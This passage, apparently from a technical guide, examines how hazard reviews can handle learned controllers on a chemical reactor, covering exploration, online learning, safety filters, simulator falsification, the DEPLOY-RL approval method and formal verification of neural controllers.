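| Heat balance | No | Yes | Yes, but other faults look the same | Only if it includes what the simulator left out |
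| Independent physical model | Yes | Yes | Not if it uses the same sensor | Yes, unless it has the same omission |
| Second temperature sensor | No | No | Yes, unless both drift together | No |
| Operator | Once the temperature moves the wrong way | If the operator knows both practices | Not from displays that use the same sensor | Usually only after the result |

In the drifting sensor example, coolant is 7.5% below normal and nothing else has changed, so a heat balance gives a reactor temperature of 87 °C. The sensor reads 84 °C, which is 3 °C lower. A less active catalyst would produce the same gap by releasing less heat, so a second sensor is still useful.

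The heat balance also detects the averaged practice. Half the normal feed should release about half the normal heat, but the cold reactor releases only 30%. A mass balance may miss this, because the same total mass can leave the reactor whether or not the feed has reacted.

When a controller misled by a false regression cuts coolant by 10%, the reactor warms from 85 °C to 89 °C, exactly as the heat balance predicts. The balance only tests whether the readings agree with each other, so it can't show whether the cut was sensible.

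An independent model can test a controller's move by predicting its result. Both its data and its software have to be independent. Two networks fitted to the same controlled records could both predict that more coolant heats the reactor, so their agreement wouldn't show that the prediction is right. A simple physical model with rough numbers would be a better check here than a second accurate network.

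Comparing the controller's own forecast with the measured temperature can also reveal an error, if the plant displays the forecast. In the false regression example, the controller forecasts that cutting coolant will lower the reactor's temperature from 85 °C to 84 °C. If the reactor instead warms by 0.5 °C a minute, it reaches 86 °C after two minutes and the error is already plain, whereas the alarm would take eight minutes to sound. A biased sensor would defeat this check, since the reading can follow the forecast while the actual temperature does not.

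Teams are more likely to overrate the operator than any other safeguard. In Wen's typical figures for layer of protection analysis, operators fail to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten. The method multiplies how often an initiating event occurs by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose a serious sensor bias occurs once in ten years and the operator's response is the only safeguard. An alarm on a separate sensor would reduce the accident rate to about once in 100 years. If the alarm uses the biased sensor, it never sounds, so the operator's response can't be counted as a safeguard and the rate stays at once in ten years.

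Wen's figure is for alarms in general and does not measure how operators respond to a learned controller. It is probably optimistic for a controller that has been right for months, because the operator has good reason to expect it to be right again. However, as Wen notes, people can draw on varied sources, whereas a controller reads a fixed set of instruments. An operator who hears a pump change pitch may realise that a normal flow reading is false.

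An operator who notices a wrong output also needs to be able to correct it. Wen cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a conflict between pilots and an automatic system that did not adapt to their corrections. That system was not a learned controller, and the pilots had far less time than most plant operators do. The comparison still gives a review team a reason to check whether the controller would reverse a manual coolant change a minute later.

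### Entries that a team can check

A team can replace "plausible but wrong" with one entry for each mechanism that produces such an output, and give each entry a check that the controller could fail. The phrase itself is too vague to list because it fits any bad decision until somebody discovers it, and a team can't assign a safeguard to errors that nobody would notice.

| Mechanism | Deviation on the example reactor | Check | Result that fails the check |
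|---|---|---|---|
| False effect | Coolant falls while the reactor is above 84 °C and warming | Raise coolant by 2% in the model and on the steady plant | Model's temperature does not fall, or the two changes differ by more than 0.3 °C |
| Averaged practices | Feed is between 10% and 90% of normal while the reactor is below 78 °C | Run the network on every recorded cold state | Feed is more than 10 percentage points from both practices |
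| Biased sensor | Coolant is more than 5% below what the heat balance requires while the temperature reads 84 °C | Make the simulated sensor read 3 °C low | No warning within an hour |
| Simulator error | Reactor settles more than 1 °C hotter than predicted | Hold the plant for a day, under supervision, at the operating point the controller prefers | Measured temperature is more than 1 °C above the prediction |
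| Reward error | Controller adds heat while the reactor is above 88 °C | Calculate the reward for a trip and for a slow recovery | The trip scores better |

The developers can do the reward check on paper before training starts. The network check on cold states needs only the records and a trained network. The coolant test disturbs the plant, but a 2% rise cools the example reactor by only 0.8 °C, so the test is worth doing to find out whether a model has the wrong sign.

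Some entries will have no practical check. If nobody can measure unreacted feed more than once every eight hours, for example, a soft sensor can be wrong for that long. The safeguard column should then read "none for up to eight hours" instead of "operator monitoring", so the team can decide whether the reactor would be safe for eight hours with a wrong estimate.

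## When do exploration and online learning count as deviations?

A learned controller can run on a plant in three ways. A frozen controller has fixed weights and always makes the move it rates best. An exploring controller sometimes makes a move to test its effect. A controller that learns online changes its weights while in service.

A team should ask about exploration and online learning separately, because a controller can do one without the other. Many controllers do both, since data from experiments is useful only if something learns from it. But a controller with fixed weights still experiments on the plant if someone leaves the random moves from training switched on. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) describes the opposite case, a set of 14 sea gates in Denmark. Software learns a new strategy in a simulator whenever a new weather forecast arrives, so the strategy in use keeps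 changing although nobody experiments with the real gates.

The timing of updates also matters. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) separates learning during a deployment from learning between deployments. If the controller is updated between deployments, somebody can check the new version before it moves a valve.

### Why a controller experiments

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of exploration on real equipment. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane used a learned controller to run the cooling plants of two large sites. They had less than a year of records from the old rule-based controller, and many of its settings had never changed. Networks trained on those records often made predictions without using the control moves. The predictions still scored well because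 the moves hardly varied, but they were little use for choosing a move. The learned controller varied its moves, which produced much better training data.

An experiment that warms the example reactor by 2 °C does what the algorithm's designers intended, but it departs from the plant's intent to stay near 84 °C. If the written intent doesn't mention experiments, every experiment is a deviation under the guide word "as well as". Allowing experiments without limits would mean that none counts as a deviation, so the team has to write an allowance that limits their size, duration and timing.

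Process engineers already have a precedent for exploration in the step test, in which they change one variable by a set amount and record how the plant responds.

| | Planned step test | Unrestricted exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A date and time agreed with the shift | Any minute, including during a disturbance |
| Size | Fixed beforehand, such as 2% more coolant | Random |
| Variables | Usually one | Often all of them together |
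| Supervision | An engineer watches and can stop it | The operator may not know it is happening |
| End | When the plant settles | When somebody turns the randomness off |

An exploring controller could meet most of the conditions in the middle column, for example by experimenting only on weekday mornings while the reactor is steady. It should also mark each experiment on the operator's screen and in the historian, because otherwise nobody can tell an experiment from a fault. Marking is harder when the same move both controls the process and serves as an experiment, as with the "dual-control" agents that Bloor and colleagues describe, which optimise a batch process while identifying its unknown properties.

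### Random moves on the example reactor

Suppose the controller adds independent random changes to its three outputs, with standard deviations of 2% for feed, 2% for coolant and 1 °C for preheat. If it holds each combination until the reactor settles, the standard deviation of the temperature is

√((0.4 × 2)² + (0.4 × 2)² + (0.6 × 1)²) = √1.64 = 1.28 °C

Assuming a normal distribution, an experiment starting from 84 °C has a probability of about 0.00005 of reaching the alarm at 89 °C, which is 3.9 standard deviations away. From 88 °C, the probability is about 0.22. With one experiment an hour, that is roughly two alarms every five years from 84 °C and five a day from 88 °C.

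Experiments also add to the reactor's ordinary variation. The next table uses the same hourly calculation as the earlier table on running close to constraints.

| Average temperature | Ordinary standard deviation | Trip-level crossings a year without experiments | With hourly experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 °C | 2 °C | 0.0025 | 0.11 |
| 86.5 °C | 1 °C | Practically none | 0.02 |
| 88 °C | 1 °C | 0.000009 | 1 |
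| 88 °C | 2 °C | 12 | 50 |

The third row matters most because steadier control was the justification for running at 88 °C, and these experiments make control less steady. An owner can reasonably run near the limit or experiment, but should not do both at once.

The effect also depends on how long each move lasts. Suppose the controller draws new random moves every minute, and the reactor takes ten minutes to complete about 63% of its response to a change. Most of the moves then cancel out before the reactor responds, and the standard deviation of the temperature falls from 1.28 to 0.29 °C. Shorter moves are safer, but they reveal less about slow effects and wear out the valves faster. An entry therefore needs to include how long each move lasts as well as its size.

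### Bounded moves and safety filters

The simplest restraint is to cap the size of each experiment. If experiments can't exceed 2% for feed, 2% for coolant and 1 °C for preheat, the worst combination adds 2.2 °C to the reactor temperature. A reactor at 84 °C would then reach 86.2 °C, but one at 88 °C would reach 90.2 °C. A cap is enough only if the reactor starts far enough from the alarm, the usual gains still hold and nobody loosens the cap carelessly. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes a learned controller at the water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada, that adjusts the dose of coagulant (a chemical that makes dirt clump together) within limits that the operators manage.

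A safety filter checks each proposed move before the plant receives it. Luo and colleagues' controller did this every five minutes:

1. It generated about 100,000 candidate moves that obeyed all the fixed limits on its outputs.
2. Several neural networks predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on 24 other limits, such as water temperatures.
3. It discarded any candidate predicted to break a limit, after adding a margin that grew with the disagreement between the networks.
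4. It usually chose the remaining move with the lowest predicted energy use, penalising uncertainty. Occasionally it experimented instead, favouring moves whose energy use was low or uncertain.

If no move was safe, the old controller took over again, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

The margin helps only if the networks disagree when they are wrong, and networks trained on the same records may not.

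Other filters replace an unsafe move with the nearest safe one, as *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* proposes for data centres. A controller that learns must record the move that the plant received. Suppose it requests an 8% coolant cut, the filter reduces this to 3%, and the example reactor warms by 1.2 °C. If the training data records the 8% request, the controller learns that each 1% cut warms the reactor by 0.15 °C instead of the true 0.4 °C, which makes its next version worse.

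### Learned safe sets

Some methods start with a few settings known to be safe and extend that set through experiments. Suppose engineers know that the example reactor warms by at most 0.6 °C for each 1% cut in coolant, and that the sensor is accurate to within 0.5 °C. With coolant 5% below normal, the sensor reads 86 °C, so the reactor is at 86.5 °C at most. A further 2.5% cut can add at most 1.5 °C, so the reactor will stay at or below 88 °C. The controller tries that cut, takes a new reading and repeats the calculation.

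The method depends on the 0.6 °C bound being correct. If the reaction speeds up and the true effect near 86 °C is 1 °C per 1%, the same cut could take the reactor to 89 °C.

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) recommend this kind of explicit bound. They criticise the more popular SafeOpt family of methods, which estimate safety with a Gaussian process and treat a setting as safe if the estimate is acceptable even after a margin for uncertainty. The theory specifies how large the margin must be, but every earlier implementation that they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, usually two standard deviations. This loses the safety guarantee, and their simulations showed that it can cause violations. Calculating the correct margin requires an upper limit on a mathematical measure of how sharply the unknown function can vary,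 and engineers currently have no reliable way to set that limit.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also cites safety violations caused by wrong settings in the Gaussian process. It notes that safe methods of this type need someone to supply a safe starting set.

The recent work closest to a process plant is *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026). Its controller starts from an approximate linear model and learns the remaining behaviour during operation. A safety layer allows a move only if the process should still return towards its normal state under a pessimistic prediction. In a simulation of three connected water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%, one level briefly fell to 44.8% without the safety layer, while no level left the band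 in about 2,000 seconds with it.

That test was short and the violation was small. In a simpler test, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 34% of the time with several common settings. The guarantee also covers single steps, not the accumulated risk. If each one-minute step had a 0.01% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a day would be about 13%.

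In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require each plan to satisfy the constraints in several sampled models at once. They tested this method in simulation and on real robots. The method protects a plant only if at least one sampled model behaves much like the real plant.

### Learning only in a simulator

The strictest way to limit exploration is to do all the experiments in a simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) cites the risk of unsafe temperatures as a reason for this approach. The controller then inherits any errors in the simulator.

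*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a gradual release for data centre cooling controllers. After simulator training and hardware checks, the controller runs in "shadow mode", where it reads live data and its moves are logged but not carried out. It then gets supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the system. Shadow mode makes it easy to find strange moves, but it can't show what they would have done, because the old controller is still running the plant.

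### Trials on real equipment

| Trial | Experiments and learning | Duration | Reported result | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooling plants (Luo and colleagues) | Experimented on the plant and retrained daily | 3 months each | 9% and 13% less energy | Predicted limits broken about as often as under the old controller |
| Data centre cooling (Zhan and colleagues) | Trained offline, with no exploration on the plant | About 2,000 hours | 14 to 21% less cooling energy | None |
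| Drayton Valley water treatment | Adapted to changing conditions | Not given | 13% less chemical | Not given |

The cooling trials alternated daily between the learned controller and the old one, which made the weather and demand similar for both. The learned controller could never break the 59 limits on its outputs, but it could occasionally break the 24 limits that depended on predictions. Some of those 24 were too tight, and the old controller broke them too. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each change of controller from their analysis. That makes sense for measuring energy use, but those hours matter most for a safety review. They also didn't test the learned controller without exploration, so nobody can tell which violations exploration caused.

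Their account of the limits is useful for writing a deviation list. A facility manager could easily recognise bad situations but found it very hard to list them all beforehand. Some of the limits managers chose also conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action.

Zhan and colleagues (2025) show in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a controller can do well without experimenting on the plant. The comparison doesn't show whether exploration is worth the risk, because the buildings, limits and baselines differed.

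Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports the savings at the water plant but includes no record of violations. Amii's *ISL Adapt* reports that in a related pilot, all the treated water went to the sewer while the team experimented. Discarding the water is probably the best safeguard in any of these trials, because it doesn't depend on a model. But few chemical plants can discard their product, and doing so wouldn't stop a reactor from overheating.

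No published trial appears to cover a neural network experimenting on a commercial exothermic reactor, but products that learn continuously are already on sale for water systems. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a 2026 product that learns from a year or two of plant history and then keeps adapting, while operators can take over at any time. According to 01net's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, the product needs no manual retuning cycles. Engineers could also check the controller during those cycles, so a plant that drops them should schedule the check separately.

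### When the running controller is not the one reviewed

Online learning can make a correct worksheet out of date because it changes the controller's weights after the team has reviewed them. The screen, the limits and the controller's name may all stay the same.

There are good reasons to update a controller while it is in use. Coblin and colleagues list rainfall, temperature, filter condition and sensor drift among the things that change how the system at the Drayton Valley plant behaves. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses data from the running process to correct a reactor controller trained on an imperfect model. A frozen controller can also become wrong as the plant changes, but the team still knows which controller it has.

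*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, UK, 2024) calls online learning "not consistent with conventional functional safety standards" where machine learning can affect safety. Those standards require an impact assessment and renewed testing before a changed system returns to service. A controller can affect safety even when a separate trip provides the protection, because it affects how often the trip has to act.

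Wiggins and Hume argue that online learning may change how often a safety system has to act and how quickly control passes to it, so the review's assumptions hold only for a limited period.

Suppose the example reactor's temperature starts at an average of 84 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and each weekly update raises the average by 0.1 °C. Nobody would notice the effect of a single update. But if the safety study assumed at most one demand on the trip in ten years, that assumption fails after about 16 weeks, when the average reaches 85.6 °C. Updates can also affect handover. If the reactor is warming twice as fast as in the earlier example, the operator has one minute before the alarm instead of two.

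An expiry date on the review is sensible but not enough, since one bad update could invalidate its assumptions the same day. Counting trips won't help much either, because a plant would take years to record enough of them. The average temperature, its variation and the number of handovers give earlier warning.

Frequent updates also leave little evidence about each version. If a controller changes daily and one version runs its day without an alarm, its true rate could still be as high as three alarms a day, at 95% confidence. Months of good operation are evidence about the updating procedure more than about the current version, and that evidence is useful only while the procedure and the plant stay much the same.

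### Forgetting, faulty sensors and rollback

A neural network uses the same weights in many plant states, so training on recent data can change its moves in a state that hasn't occurred for months. If the training store holds the latest 100,000 one-minute records, it covers 69 days and has no record of low-load operation that ended 70 days ago. Developers can reserve space for rare regimes, but old records can mislead. Luo and colleagues found that cleaning a heat exchanger or recalibrating a sensor suddenly changed the data.

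A faulty sensor does more lasting harm to a controller that learns than to one that doesn't. In the earlier example of a sensor that drifts 3 °C low, a learning controller may come to treat the reduced coolant flow as normal for the current feed and keep using it for a while after a technician repairs the sensor.

These entries could go in the reactor's worksheet.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard before or during updates | Version to restore |
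|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average is more than 0.5 °C above that of the reviewed version | Small changes accumulate over several updates | More than one trip demand in ten years after 16 weeks | Compare each version with the reviewed one, not with last week's | Latest version within 0.5 °C |
| Coolant stays at normal flow when feed is 20% below normal | Training data no longer includes low load | Reactor settles at 76 °C and unreacted feed builds up | Test every version on saved low-load states | Latest version that passes the low-load test |
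| Coolant is 7.5% below normal at normal feed | Controller learned from a sensor that read 3 °C low | Reactor settles at 87 °C | Stop updates when two temperature sensors differ by more than 1 °C | Last version from before the sensor drifted |

The IET suggests automated tests that check each changed model against the original pass criteria. Version control should cover everything that affects the controller's moves, including the weights, input scaling, limits, exploration settings and training data. After a sensor fault, engineers have to remove the false records, or the controller will relearn the same mistake at the next update.

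Rolling back to an old controller does not undo changes in the plant since that controller was trained. At the fouling rate in the earlier example, a version from 16 weeks ago may supply 8% too little coolant, and the reactor would settle at 87.2 °C. Engineers should first run the old version in shadow mode, while the conventional loops run the reactor, before giving it control.

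## How far can testing find deviations that nobody listed?

Simulator testing can find combinations of conditions that make a learned controller fail, and how severe each condition has to be, even if nobody on the review team thought of them. It can do this only for the kinds of conditions that both the simulator and the test plan include.

### Searching a simulator for failures

A search for failures, which engineers call falsification, has four steps:

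1. The team chooses stress variables, which are conditions that the test can make worse, and sets a range for each.
2. The controller runs in the simulator under one combination of them.
3. A formula scores the run by how close it came to a failure.
4. An algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next combination.

Suppose warm weather can heat the example reactor by up to 6 °C, and a dirty strainer can cut its normal coolant flow by up to 10%. The controller responds only by requesting up to 10% more coolant, which cools the reactor by up to 4 °C.

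| Warm weather | Coolant held back | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| +6 °C | None | 86 °C |
| None | 10% | 84 °C |
| +6 °C | 10% | 90 °C |

A HAZOP team would probably list both conditions and judge each one harmless on its own. Only about 2% of the possible combinations reach the alarm at 89 °C, so 50 random runs would miss them all about one time in three. A search algorithm does better because it scores a run that reaches 87 °C as worse than one that reaches 85 °C, and uses those scores to choose what to test next.

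A score based on temperature alone gives the search no direction in a third of the combinations, because the controller holds the reactor at exactly 84 °C in all of them. Adding the unused cooling capacity to the score would fix this.

Elimelech and Lahijanian (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, treat the neural controller as a black box, so the search needs no access to its weights. They aim to find a failure with as little simulation as possible, because detailed simulators are slow. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a method that saves time by searching a quick approximate model first. It handles false findings by running more simulations, retraining the quick model and searching again.

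### DEPLOY-RL, step by step

Almost any controller fails under enough stress, so finding one failure isn't enough for an owner to decide whether to install it. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) turns the search for failures into a decision to approve a controller, reject it or abstain.

**The score.** Each run gets

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time ÷ length of run)

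Tail risk measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. A run fails if it scores below 0.8, so a passing run can still break constraints. For example, a controller scores 0.84 if it breaks them 10% of the time, has a tail risk of 0.3 and spends 10% of the run recovering. In a run of 480 one-minute steps, one minute above the trip temperature would lower the score by only about 0.001 through the violation rate. A team using this score on a reactor should make any trip an automatic failure.

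The boundary search starts with 50 runs, then uses a Gaussian process to predict the score of untried combinations and the uncertainty of each prediction. It gives priority to combinations that have a predicted score close to 0.8, have a large uncertainty, and are likely to occur in the plant. A written "deployment contract" defines which conditions are likely, and in this study it mixes 70% ordinary conditions with 30% stressed ones.

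With the published settings, likelihood can add up to 10 points to a combination's priority, uncertainty about 2, and closeness to the boundary at most 1, so the search can heavily favour common conditions. This suits estimating how often a controller will fail, but a deviation list must also include the rare condition that causes a runaway.

**The conformal bound.** A small neural network uses a summary of the search to predict the risk that the controller is unsafe, meaning that it fails in more than 5% of the contract's conditions. Jang and colleagues calculated the prediction error for 500 other controllers whose safety they had measured in fresh runs. The error is zero for a safe controller and 1 minus the predicted risk for an unsafe one. They then added the 451st smallest error to every new prediction as a margin.

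The method approves a controller if the predicted risk plus the margin is at most 5%, and rejects it if the predicted risk alone exceeds 5%. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves a conventional controller running the process. With a margin of 2%, it would approve a controller with a predicted risk of 2%, abstain at 4% and reject at 7%.

Jang and colleagues tested this on a papermaking simulator and on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993. In the papermaking tests, they varied sensor noise, delay and drift. The Tennessee Eastman model has 52 measured variables and 21 programmed disturbances, to which they added noise and sticking valves. Each run covered 48 simulated hours.

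| Method | Unsafe share of approved controllers | Share approved or rejected | Search runs | Unsafe share when each method decides 85% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 152 | 4.8% |
| Group of neural networks | 8.6% | 79.8% | 320 | 8.2% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2% | 81.4% | 280 | 8.8% |
| Boundary search without the contract | Not given | Not given | 185 | 7.2% |

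The main comparison is 4.4% against 8.6% for the best baseline. The last column is fairer because a method can look safer by deciding fewer cases, and there the advantage shrinks to 4.8% against 7.2%. The 152 runs also cover only the search. Jang and colleagues consider the random error in the safety labels small with 500 runs per controller, and running each of the 500 calibration controllers that many times would add 250,000 runs.

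The option to abstain improved safety more than targeted sampling did. The unsafe share rose to 12.0% without targeted sampling and to 16.4% without the option to abstain. But robust predictive control, the type of control used as the fallback, itself had an unsafe share of 11.2% in the same tests.

### What the guarantee promises

The mathematical guarantee is that at most 10% of all candidates will be both approved and unsafe. The 4.4% is the unsafe share of the approved controllers, which is the figure an owner cares about. DEPLOY-RL measures this share but doesn't guarantee a limit on it. If the method considers 1,000 candidates and approves 150, of which 90 are unsafe, then only 9% of all candidates are both approved and unsafe. The guarantee holds, even though 60% of the approved controllers are unsafe.

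The guarantee can also hold when the predictions are worthless. If only 8% of the calibration controllers are unsafe, at least 460 of the 500 errors are zero, so the margin is zero. Approving every candidate would then satisfy the guarantee, because only about 8% of candidates are unsafe.

The guarantee also assumes that the new controller comes from the same source as the calibration controllers, which Jang and colleagues produced by varying the training settings and random starting points. A plant would more likely train many controllers and submit the one it prefers. The paper lists such selection as one of the things that break the guarantee.

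### The stress variables are also a list

The papermaking tests and the Tennessee Eastman process both use deviations that people specified in advance. The papermaking tests use noise, delay and drift as stress variables, and the Tennessee Eastman process has 21 programmed disturbances. Downs and Vogel labelled five of their disturbances "unknown", but they still had to write the code for them.

A search can find new facts about the variables in its simulator. It might show that sensor noise is harmless until the delay exceeds three minutes, which a HAZOP team would be unlikely to guess. But the night the example reactor received an unrecorded feed grade, the danger depended on how much heat that feed released. If the simulator has no variable for that heat, more runs won't reveal the problem. Testing with the wind and sensor disturbances in RL-STPA has the same limit.

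A search can also handle only a limited number of variables. DEPLOY-RL's Gaussian process works with about 5 to 10. Noise, bias and delay on three sensors already make nine, before the team adds weather, fouling or catalyst activity. The team has to leave some variables out, and the search can't find deviations in those any more than in variables nobody thought of.

A partial remedy is to vary effects instead of causes. The team could replace warm weather with "up to 6 °C of extra heat from any source", which would also cover a hotter feed or a side reaction that nobody had considered. The search can also vary the effect over time. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) lets its search shape the input signal freely within bounds when testing a neural controller for a levitating magnet. A similar search on the reactor could find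 a sequence of small heat changes that makes the controller overshoot.

This is probably the best way to make testing depend less on the team's imagination. It still misses anything that changes how the reactor responds, such as a feed that doubles the effect of preheat, and anything people do, such as widening the controller's limits.

### What 1,000 clean runs show

If a controller fails each run with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%.

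If each run covers one day, a failure rate of 0.3% is about one failure a year. To show at the same confidence that failures happen no more than once in ten years, the team needs about 11,000 days without a failure. That is practical in a simulator but would take 30 years on the plant.

The bound is much weaker for rare regimes. If 1% of the runs include a start-up, 1,000 runs contain only ten, and the upper bound on the failure rate during start-up is 26%. The team should test start-ups separately instead of waiting for them to occur by chance.

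The rule also requires runs drawn at random from the conditions the plant will meet. Runs from a failure search don't qualify because the search algorithm chose them. A thousand runs that all use the same week of weather records aren't independent with respect to weather. If a run fails and the developers retrain the controller, the count goes back to zero.

Even a perfect count covers only random error. The 0.3% doesn't include failures caused by conditions missing from the simulator, because those failures can't occur in any simulated run.

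### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves a statement for every state in a region, including the states between those a test would try. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues distinguish statements about a network alone from statements about its behaviour in a feedback loop.

Proving a statement about the network alone, such as "when the temperature reads 86 to 90 °C, the controller never sets coolant below normal," requires no model of the plant. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how their software proves such statements in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the network's output over the whole range of readings. If the bounds are too wide to settle the question, it splits the range and tries again.

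On the example reactor, the bounds for 86 to 90 °C might be 1% below normal and 9% above, which doesn't rule out a cut. If the range is split at 88 °C, the bounds might be 0.5% to 5% above normal in the lower half and 3% to 9% above in the upper half, which rules out a cut and proves the statement. The software returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and "unknown" may only mean that it ran out of time.

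The same approach works for joint moves. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) describes how to calculate the largest output that a neural controller can give for any state in a region. Engineers could apply this to the reactor's combined heating effect. If the largest effect is below 4 °C, the network never breaks the joint limit in that region.

This doesn't show that the moves keep the reactor cool. Showing that requires a model of how the reactor responds. One method calculates every state that the plant could reach after one move, then after two, and so on. Another looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls after every move until the plant returns to its setpoint. Very close to the setpoint, the fall is too small to check reliably, so *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*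 (2026) leaves a small region around the setpoint out of the check. Under suitable conditions, the check still shows that the plant stays near the setpoint, which is enough for most purposes.

A proof applies only to the equations in the model. Suppose engineers prove that the controller holds the reactor at 84 °C when feed rises by 10%, because it adds 10% more coolant. If the model assumes that each extra 1% of coolant lowers the temperature by 0.4 °C, but the true figure is 0.2 °C, the reactor settles at 86 °C even though the proof is correct for the model.

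Engineers can build some uncertainty into the proof. Li and colleagues show how to cover every disturbance within stated bounds, and the reactor's engineers could similarly require the result to hold for any coolant effect between 0.3 and 0.5 °C. But somebody still has to choose those bounds, and the proof would not cover an effect of 0.2 °C.

Someone also has to write the statement that the verification software tries to prove. Fink and colleagues describe a safety engineer, a control engineer and a formal methods specialist translating a requirement into mathematics, often over several rounds. Verification therefore mainly checks deviations already on the list. It can add to the list when a proof fails, because the software may return a state in which the network does something nobody expected.

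### Proofs for process plants

Published proofs for process equipment are rare and small. Lopez Miguel (2023), in *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code*, verified a neural controller for a cooling tower at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The verification covered both the network and the code for the industrial computer that runs the controller. A proof about the original network alone would miss an error in translating it into code.

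In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) present the closest recent match to the example reactor. Their simulated stirred-tank reactor has four states, all chemical concentrations, and the controller changes the concentration of one feed. They first designed a predictive controller that keeps the process within its constraints even if each move is wrong by up to 0.05 mol/L (10% of the permitted range). They then trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to copy that controller.

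The certificate has to show that the network's error never exceeds 0.05. The permitted error at the training points was 0.01. Between them, the error can grow by at most 6.65 per unit of distance, a limit set by how fast the two controllers' outputs can change. If every state is within 0.006 of a training point, the error is therefore at most 0.01 + 6.65 × 0.006 = 0.0499. Covering the four-dimensional region this densely took 6,417,883 training points.

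The largest error in 16,000 simulated moves was 0.0009, and the network broke no constraints. However, the certificate is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because part of the 6.65 is an estimate of how sharply the predictive controller's output changes. The estimate comes from 10,000 sample points, and the output could change more sharply elsewhere. The theory also requires each state to share a smooth region of the predictive controller with a nearby training point, which close spacing alone doesn't ensure.

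The method quickly becomes impractical for larger plants. Four states needed about 50 points per dimension, so at the same spacing a fifth state would raise the total to about 320 million points and a sixth to about 16 billion. This reactor also runs at a constant temperature, so it lacks the most important danger in the example reactor.

The network calculates a move in 0.59 milliseconds on average, compared with 20.73 milliseconds for the predictive controller, but the paper gives no run time for building the certificate. No paper on a process example from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how long a proof took. The best available figures come from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which compares verification tools on 12 neural control problems, none of them a process plant. The table gives results for one of the tools, CORA.

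| Problem | Hidden layers | Simulated time | Run time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 5 s | 33 s | Proved |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | 412 s | Proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | 2 s | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | 95 s | Undecided |

How developers train a network can matter more for verification than its size. The two navigation networks are the same size, but the one trained on sets of states instead of single points took far less time to verify. In the docking problem, the simulations looked stable, but the calculated set of reachable states grew too large to prove anything.

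These proofs also cover only short periods. The quadrotor proof covers 50 control moves, which a controller acting once a minute makes in under an hour. The method that follows reachable states move by move would have to cover many more moves for a slow reactor, and its bounds tend to loosen as the number of moves grows.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports verifying controllers 40 to 10,000 times faster than an older solver. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes an approximate controller with 203,000 parameters, tested without a plant. But for feedback loops, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit of reachability methods at hundreds of neurons. A plant could probably use a network that small, but a trustworthy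 model of a unit with hundreds of sensors is much harder to get.

### When the simulator differs from the plant

DEPLOY-RL's results depend on the plant meeting the conditions in the contract. When conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At 30%, it reached 19.4%, and regular recalibration reduced that to 9.2%. These figures cover a mismatch in operating conditions, and the paper has no similar test for errors in the simulator's physics.

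Jang and colleagues checked the papermaking simulator against held-out production records. They compared the spread of the readings, how the readings changed over time, and the response to step changes. These are good checks of normal operation, but a failure search depends on the simulator being accurate near the constraints.

A small error in the simulator can move the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions a long way. In the search example, the simulator let the controller add 10% more coolant. If the real pump can supply only 7% more, warm weather and a blocked strainer together take the reactor to 91.2 °C instead of 90 °C, and the share of combinations that reach the alarm rises from 2% to 10%. A controller that narrowly passed in the simulator could therefore fail on the plant in fairly ordinary weather.

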